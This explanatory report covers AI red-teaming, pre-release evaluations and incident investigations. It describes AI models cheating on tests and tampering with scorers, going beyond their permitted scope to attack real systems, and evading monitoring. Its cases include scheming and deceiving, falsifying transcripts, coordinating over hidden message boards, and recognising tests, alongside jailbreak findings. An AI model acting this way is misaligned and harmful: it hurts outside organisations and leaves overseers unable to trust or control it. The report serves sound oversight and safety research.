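Gray Swan has since run further competitions, and developers use the resulting attacks to test new models. OpenAI reports that 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra when the attacker gets 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is substantial, but the attacks date from April 2026 or earlier and Astra came out in September, so people who could study Astra and adapt to it would probably do better.

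### Finding, fixing and retesting

Red-teaming does more good if the developer fixes what the team finds and lets it try again. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described doing this with AISI and CAISI. AISI says its biosecurity red-teaming with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI said that it took no more than one business day to fix two security flaws that CAISI had reported in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI also described several months of work with AISI on the safeguards against biological misuse, in which AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI tested it again.

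The GPT-5.5 case is less satisfactory because the cycle stopped before AISI could complete the last step. OpenAI had also hired expert red-teamers for separate campaigns, and it reports that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. This shows that OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks. AISI's first result had measured how long it took AISI to find one, and OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how long AISI would have needed to find a new one in the final version.

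By the release of GPT-6 Astra, retesting had become a large part of OpenAI's process. The company retried known jailbreaks, tested variations on them, and searched for new ones. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful hacks on the benchmark it used, but the search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop hacking tools. OpenAI introduced fixes, which it says it is still testing.

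Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search was more successful, but this may partly reflect its staff's greater access. The outside testers had a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI's staff could also read the model's reasoning and the internal rules that the safeguards enforced, which OpenAI acknowledges made jailbreaks easier to find.

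But the outside teams' results are hard to compare with those of OpenAI's own search. An outside team's jailbreak counted only if it got past the company's rules without making the model much worse at the task, so "no qualifying jailbreaks" doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fell short of that standard. OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks from its own search met the standard, and it may also have fixed some of them before the outside teams began.

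*OpenAI's Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. But the test also left out the filters around the model, so it underestimates the protection in the finished product. OpenAI took half the attacks from a system whose output it hadn't used in training, which is some evidence that Astra had learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks.

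### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Security theater is protection that looks reassuring without making anyone much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, apply the term to the way companies and policymakers talk about red-teaming. They surveyed published research and recent industry exercises, and found no agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, what testers should attack, who should do it and with what resources, or what should happen to the results. A company could therefore say it had red-teamed a model after almost any amount of work.

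Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as a solution to every possible risk. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer about each exercise.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming efforts work. It responds by drawing on the experience of Microsoft's team, which attacks whole products as a real adversary might instead of scoring the model alone on a benchmark. This answers part of the objection about method, but not the objection about reporting, because outsiders can't check a company's experience of its own products.

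The exercises above make it hard to dismiss the best red-teaming as theater. A test done only for show would give much the same result for a strong safeguard and a weak one, but AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards and 7 hours to get past another's. Anthropic published its questions' subject areas, its definition of success, the estimated hours of testing and an embarrassing refusal rate. Developers also changed their systems in response to what testers found.

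The criticism fits other exercises better. OpenAI reports that four private organisations tested Astra, but not who they were or how many hours they spent, so a reader can't tell whether "none found" reflects a month of skilled work or an afternoon. By contrast, readers can learn a good deal from the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5, which came from a government body with less reason to protect the company.

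*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming has become too focused on technical weaknesses in models. In the military and in cybersecurity, red-teaming questioned a whole plan, including its assumptions, whereas the AI exercises mostly start from a list of known dangers. Anthropic gave its participants ten questions, and AISI tested GPT-5.5 with hacking requests that OpenAI supplied. Such a test can show that a safeguard fails to stop the listed harms, but it does little to identify other risks in advance.

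A successful attack on the safeguards also doesn't necessarily affect a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without AISI confirming that the final safeguards worked, after OpenAI's internal advisory group found them sufficient. That decision may have been reasonable, given the other tests and the company's ability to monitor and ban users. But AISI had no power to delay the launch, and the public learned of the missing check only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

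### Protecting researchers nobody invited

All these testers had the developer's permission. An independent researcher who tries to jailbreak a commercial model usually breaks its terms of use, and the company can close their account or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this discourages research in the public interest, and they ask developers to commit to a legal and technical "safe harbor".

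The legal part of the safe harbor is a promise not to sue people for research done in good faith. The technical part protects them from losing their accounts for it. Legal protection alone is of limited use, since a researcher who loses access can't finish the work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that researchers would, in return, have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. The protection would apply even when the findings embarrassed the company.

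Criminals might claim to be researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbor. A safe harbor based on conduct deals with this fairly well after the fact, because someone who uses a jailbreak to hurt people has broken its conditions. It works less well when a company sees only an account asking for help with a weapon and has to decide whether to block it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal against suspension. Vetting would work better for the most dangerous subjects, but it would bring back some of the gatekeeping the proposal is meant to remove.

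A 2025 follow-up led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at each developer, and shared arrangements for passing reports to every company that might be affected. Gray Swan's competition strengthens the case for sharing reports. If an attack on one company's agent often works on its competitors' agents too, a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the others exposed.

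Adoption has been piecemeal. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through its bounty programme, and OpenAI has a rapid-response process for new ones. In September 2025, AISI published work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how well disclosure methods from cybersecurity suit AI safeguards. These steps mostly help people report flaws to companies that want to hear about them. A bounty also lets the company choose the target and the participants, and Anthropic turned away about half of its applicants.

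American law has changed less. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the office refused, but gave some reassurance about certain techniques. The law already protects some security research, but it probably doesn't protect researchers who bypass encryption to study other kinds of harm, such as discrimination. Researchers may also face legal risk under federal anti-hacking law, which the exemption wouldn't have removed.

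## Outside testing of frontier models before release

AI companies often let outside organisations examine a new model and its safeguards before release. METR measures how much a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would mislead or work against its users. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do some of both.

### How developers and testers arrange a test

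The developer chooses which version of the model to share with outside testers. Testing an early version leaves time to fix problems, but the public will get a different version. Testing the final version avoids this mismatch but often leaves only days before the launch.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power for the short testing time. If an evaluator turns down a bad offer, the company can release the model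 without that evaluator's test.

Short testing windows are a bigger problem as models take on longer tasks. In a test that AISI published in December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, though AISI found that a mistake in its network setup had given them an easier starting point than it intended. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A four-day window would fit about two such runs in sequence. Testers can run several copies at once, but someone still has to read the results.

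Testers usually access the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks and let METR read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR also tests some models after release without the developer's involvement, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it does so without this extra access or information.

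Government testers often examine a model with its safeguards switched off. When AISI published the network test, OpenAI replied that the institute had used a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections against hacking, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about ordinary customers, but it's less reassuring about someone who steals the model or finds a way past the protections. Those are the cases in which people most need to know what the model can do without safeguards.

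The developer may also be able to restrict what the tester publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same kind of review for its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

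Other results appear only in the developer's system card, often with little detail about how the testers reached them. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo found an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had encountered, and advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic included Apollo's advice in the system card it published when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

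The model had tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo Research writes in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo didn't think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised against deploying it because the model deceived people so often when deception would help it reach its goal.

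Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of it to a known fault in the early version, which obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts, and Anthropic dealt with the fault after those tests but before release.

This explanation is plausible, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the repair had worked, because Apollo apparently never tested the final version. A second test, on the repaired model, would have been more informative than the first, because the original fault may have hidden others. When a model misbehaves because it obeys almost any instruction, testers can easily spend their time finding examples of that and miss a subtler problem that would remain after the repair.

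It's also unclear how much difference Apollo's advice made. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo objected to, but it says it had already noticed the problem. The clearest benefit was to the public, but only because Anthropic was willing to publish an embarrassing recommendation. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for releasing models with late or missing reports.

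### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's ability to work alone as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimated the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%.

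GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on tasks by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the instructions ruled out. In one case, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate therefore depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
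|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Each method has an obvious bias. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that estimate's interval is so wide. The highest estimate is also far longer than the longest task in the set.

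METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it.

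METR took some reassurance from the cheating, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI had caught and shared further incidents from inside the company. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring catches these faults, it would probably also catch more worrying ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

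METR's argument is about how well the monitoring works rather than how well the model behaves. This makes it more reasonable than it may seem, since it appears to treat misbehaviour as reassuring and its absence as alarming. Its weak point is the inference from open faults to hidden ones, because catching a model that makes little effort to hide its cheating is little evidence that one that tries hard would also be caught. METR acknowledges that nobody can settle this with an ordinary pre-release test, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

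GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model found to cheat on tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs of a simulated security exercise, tampering with software that its target depended on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the software was outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

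AISI based the test on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra a hard hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so the attacks could not reach real people. Astra invented people to deceive software developers, submitted malicious code, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

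OpenAI had published a lower figure in Astra's system card on 3 September: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the later figure may come from a revised test. The system card's count fell to 2 of 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. In a sample of the runs most likely to produce attacks, Astra's reasoning considered the scope every time, so it had not simply overlooked the question. Astra also often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automated.

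OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within bounds. In one of them, the company gave the models very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in a system they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's test, even though both tests drew on recent incidents. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have believed that the problem was nearly solved. The conflicting results are a good argument for having several groups design tests independently, even when they study the same danger.

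AISI ran its test with the anti-hacking filters off, and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. OpenAI released Astra with those safeguards and with monitoring for misaligned behaviour. But AISI warns that monitoring and isolation may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

The main doubt about the result is whether Astra thought the attacks were real. It often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the 29.2% figure exaggerates the danger. But a model that mistakes the real world for a test could do unintended harm. In earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems.

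### When a model recognises a test

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in a test than it would elsewhere. To measure this awareness, researchers have another AI model read the tested model's chain of thought and flag places where the tested model says it may be in an evaluation.

The rate of evaluation awareness varies greatly with the test. OpenAI replayed tens of thousands of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model, and found evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's six artificial scenarios, Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and 50.6% at the highest setting. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may differ.

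These rates count only suspicions that the model writes down. OpenAI reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than earlier models did, and reveals less there about its own misbehaviour. A low rate could therefore mean that a model didn't recognise the test or that it didn't mention recognising it. A high rate doesn't prove that awareness affected the model's behaviour. To look for such an effect, OpenAI also counts cases where a model's reasoning about being watched or graded appears to have led to its good behaviour, though it concedes that these judgements can't establish cause.

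OpenAI also measures how realistic its replays are by showing GPT-5.6 Sol a real record and a replayed one and asking which is real. Sol picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this more informative than comparing awareness rates, but a model that can't distinguish two finished records may still notice something odd while doing the work.

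Models probably recognise some kinds of test more often than others. The situations that best reveal deception are often strange and dramatic, so a model may be most likely to recognise a test where testers most need it to behave as it normally would. If it recognises all of those situations without saying so, thousands more runs will not help. If recognition were random, testers could compensate with more runs. For example, if they discarded half of 300 failure-free runs because the model had recognised them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate, by the rule of three, would rise only from about 1% to about 2%.

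Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra was not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and because Apollo had only three days. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100.

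Astra also partly fits the pattern METR had warned about in June, in that it showed fewer faults in many tests while becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI attributes the fewer faults to training that made the model better aligned. In support of this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the replayed coding tasks after OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned being tested. That counts against the idea that Astra behaved well only when it said it was being watched, but Astra could also have suspected a test without writing it down.

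Making tests more realistic is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent inside a sealed test environment and trying to hide where it was. The agent still worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its human operators. Replaying real work, as OpenAI did, may be more convincing, but an outside tester can do this only if the company shares its employees' records.

Researchers disagree about how bad the situation is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue any goal much beyond the task at hand. Both could be right, since Mallen is describing today's models and Selsam is worried about how researchers will evaluate the next ones.

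### The GPT-4o update and the search for unlisted risks

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

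The warning before the launch came from OpenAI's own staff, not from outsiders. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its experts talk to each new model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the updated model felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of people using the old version.

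Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The A/B test also measured whether users liked the model, so it had the same weakness and could hardly have revealed the problem.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. An auditor could have found this gap by checking whether each published rule had a launch test. A checklist can therefore be more useful than people sometimes assume, provided that it includes all the company's promises and not just the tests it already runs.

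OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, and to block launches because of testers' concerns even when the metrics look good. The second change is closer to proactive risk identification, because a vague worry can stop a launch before anyone has defined or measured the hazard. It may also block harmless changes, since experts will feel uneasy about some of those too, and OpenAI hasn't published how often such unease turns out to be justified.

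AISI faces a similar limit. It built its supply-chain test from past incidents, and it calls detecting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

Chemical companies look for hazards before an accident by running hazard and operability studies, in which a team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if each flow, pressure or temperature were higher or lower than intended, absent or reversed. A team applying this method to the GPT-4o update would have asked what a chatbot would do if users' approval counted for more than intended. Flattery is an obvious answer, although it is easier to see in hindsight.

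In another method, failure mode and effects analysis, analysts list how each component could fail and trace the consequences. It may work less well here, because OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but caused trouble in combination. System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed for such cases. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, then examine each decision that controls the system and ask when making it, omitting it or mistiming it would be dangerous. Examining the decision to launch would have led them to ask what to do if the testers and the metrics disagreed.

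It's uncertain how many hazards these methods would find in a language model, which has no blueprint that assigns each behaviour to a part. They also require knowledge of how the company trains the model, which signals it rewards and who can stop a launch. Testers who have only a few days and access to the finished model can look for odd behaviour, but they can't do this kind of analysis.

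## The Hugging Face attack and its outside investigation

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done and why. Because the researchers started from an accident rather than a list of known dangers, they had a chance of finding hazards that nobody had thought to test for.

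### The attack

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into software through one specified weakness. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages.

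ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and came to believe that Hugging Face had data that would help them. One found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. They recognised that this was outside their assignment. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking the company.

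### Six days at OpenAI

In late July, AI executives were publicly demanding more details, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. The Decoder reported that METR was calling for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the company's own investigation. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July.

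Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out the terms and findings of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but returned twice, for six days in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse the data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' original reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

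OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, including how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because other people designed the test.

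The agreement left out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could tell readers whether redactions had affected anything important, and they wrote that none had, apart from those marked in the text.

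### What the outsiders added

OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

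Guarding the answers more closely would not have stopped the agents, which already had them and were looking for a way to deceive the scorer. A company would therefore need other safeguards to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI had disclosed the message board in a conference talk on 5 August, while the investigation was under way. The investigators mainly added to this by measuring how many agents had used the board and working out how they had organised themselves. About 1,200 agents took part in the discussions. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Agents gave each other assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of one agent working alone could hardly have revealed this behaviour.

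The investigators also got better data by questioning what OpenAI first gave them. OpenAI had selected the initial set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Those transcripts could show how agents attacked, but not reliably how many held back, because an agent that read the messages and did nothing suspicious might not be included. After the investigators noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators had already seen some of these.

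They then checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts had pieces missing. A sample of 100 can't establish this very precisely, since by the rule of three, even finding every author would have been compatible with up to 3% of messages coming from agents outside the set. But this was a check on the company's evidence, which many outside tests of AI don't include.

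The extra visits also corrected a basic misunderstanding. Until the third visit, the investigators thought the names on the board referred to phases of a large project. The names actually belonged to agents, usually ones that had coordinated hundreds of others. If the investigators had stopped after the two days originally planned, they might have published that mistake.

### What limited the investigation

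OpenAI had a reasonable explanation for the end date, since the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But the investigators could not examine how agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date, or how they had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. The attack on OpenAI's systems may matter more for safety, because agents that control a developer's systems could interfere with the records and monitoring used to catch them.

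The decision to leave out the broader pattern soon looked more important. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had not disclosed this beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The investigators' report described one attack in detail but gave readers little sense of how unusual it was.

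The investigators also had too much material to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was only one million, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. So the investigators relied on AI agents to find patterns and pick out passages for them to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

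The AI analysts made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review that case, it suggested that the original description may have made the act sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved of what the attacking agent did.

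The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch any of them lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Another company's model might have been less likely to side with the attackers, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's servers would have avoided that problem but would probably have been less capable.

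The attacking agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones.

They also could not run tests on the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that even its own researchers could no longer use it. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not, for example, give the model tasks that were possible to complete and see whether it would still cheat.

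Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter, but any resulting bias probably favoured OpenAI, so the report's most damaging findings are easier to trust than its praise for the company's openness.

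### Could investigators have more independence?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, has criticised the terms for preventing real independence. Fortune (2026) also noted that OpenAI set the terms itself and gave the investigators only a few days on site. The investigators defend the arrangement in their report, saying that OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions openly and supplied more data when asked. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

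OpenAI's cooperation made the findings much better, but the criticism still applies because OpenAI could have refused to cooperate. Another company might give investigators two days and no return visit.

Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. It could work with outside experts such as METR. They model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States.

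| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI, by invitation | The board, under federal law |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | The board |
| Access to evidence | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | Subpoena power; operators must preserve wreckage and records |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board decides, after considering claims of trade secrecy |
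| Power to order changes | None | None; the board makes recommendations |

The NTSB also relies on the airlines and manufacturers it investigates for engineers who know the aircraft, but the board leads the work and writes the findings. So OpenAI's involvement alone was not a reason to distrust the results, and the larger weakness was that OpenAI set the limits of the investigation.

Compulsory investigations would also ease the conflict that METR described, because investigators who don't need an invitation have less reason to soften a report to secure the next one. Companies may fear that what they disclose will be used against them in court. American law partly addresses this by barring the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Reports by an investigator of AI incidents could have similar protection, although people harmed by an attack might reasonably object.

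METR published its report four weeks after reaching the agreement. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish an investigation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary factual report within about a month, and an AI investigator could do the same.

Making sure the investigator hears about incidents would be harder. A plane crash is difficult to hide, and operators must report it immediately. The public learned about the hijacked wiki from journalists. Subpoena power would do little good without a duty to report incidents like that one.

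### Evaluations that harmed outsiders

OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but outside testers were involved in other breaches in 2026. A hacking evaluation can be dangerous because testers tell a capable model to attack something and usually switch off the filters that would stop it. If the model also has internet access, it may attack real people's systems.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the evaluations, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a miscommunication between Anthropic and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*.

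In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking credentials and several hundred lines of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 real targets, but was the only one of the three to eventually stop itself.

Anthropic counted six runs with unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. A small test would probably miss something so rare, and the victims were unlikely to report it. Anthropic reported that neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the activity.

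Preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to find a fourth breach before the investigators had examined anything. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found runs with internet access that the first review had missed. In one run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to another organisation's machine. The model had tried to quit its task eight times before the attack, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

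Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search found the same four breaches and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but it is consistent with a detection probability as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also knew about those four cases when it designed the search, and it used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude.

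Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured evaluations. In a test that AISI reported on 4 August, however, the internet access was deliberate. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during the test and used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

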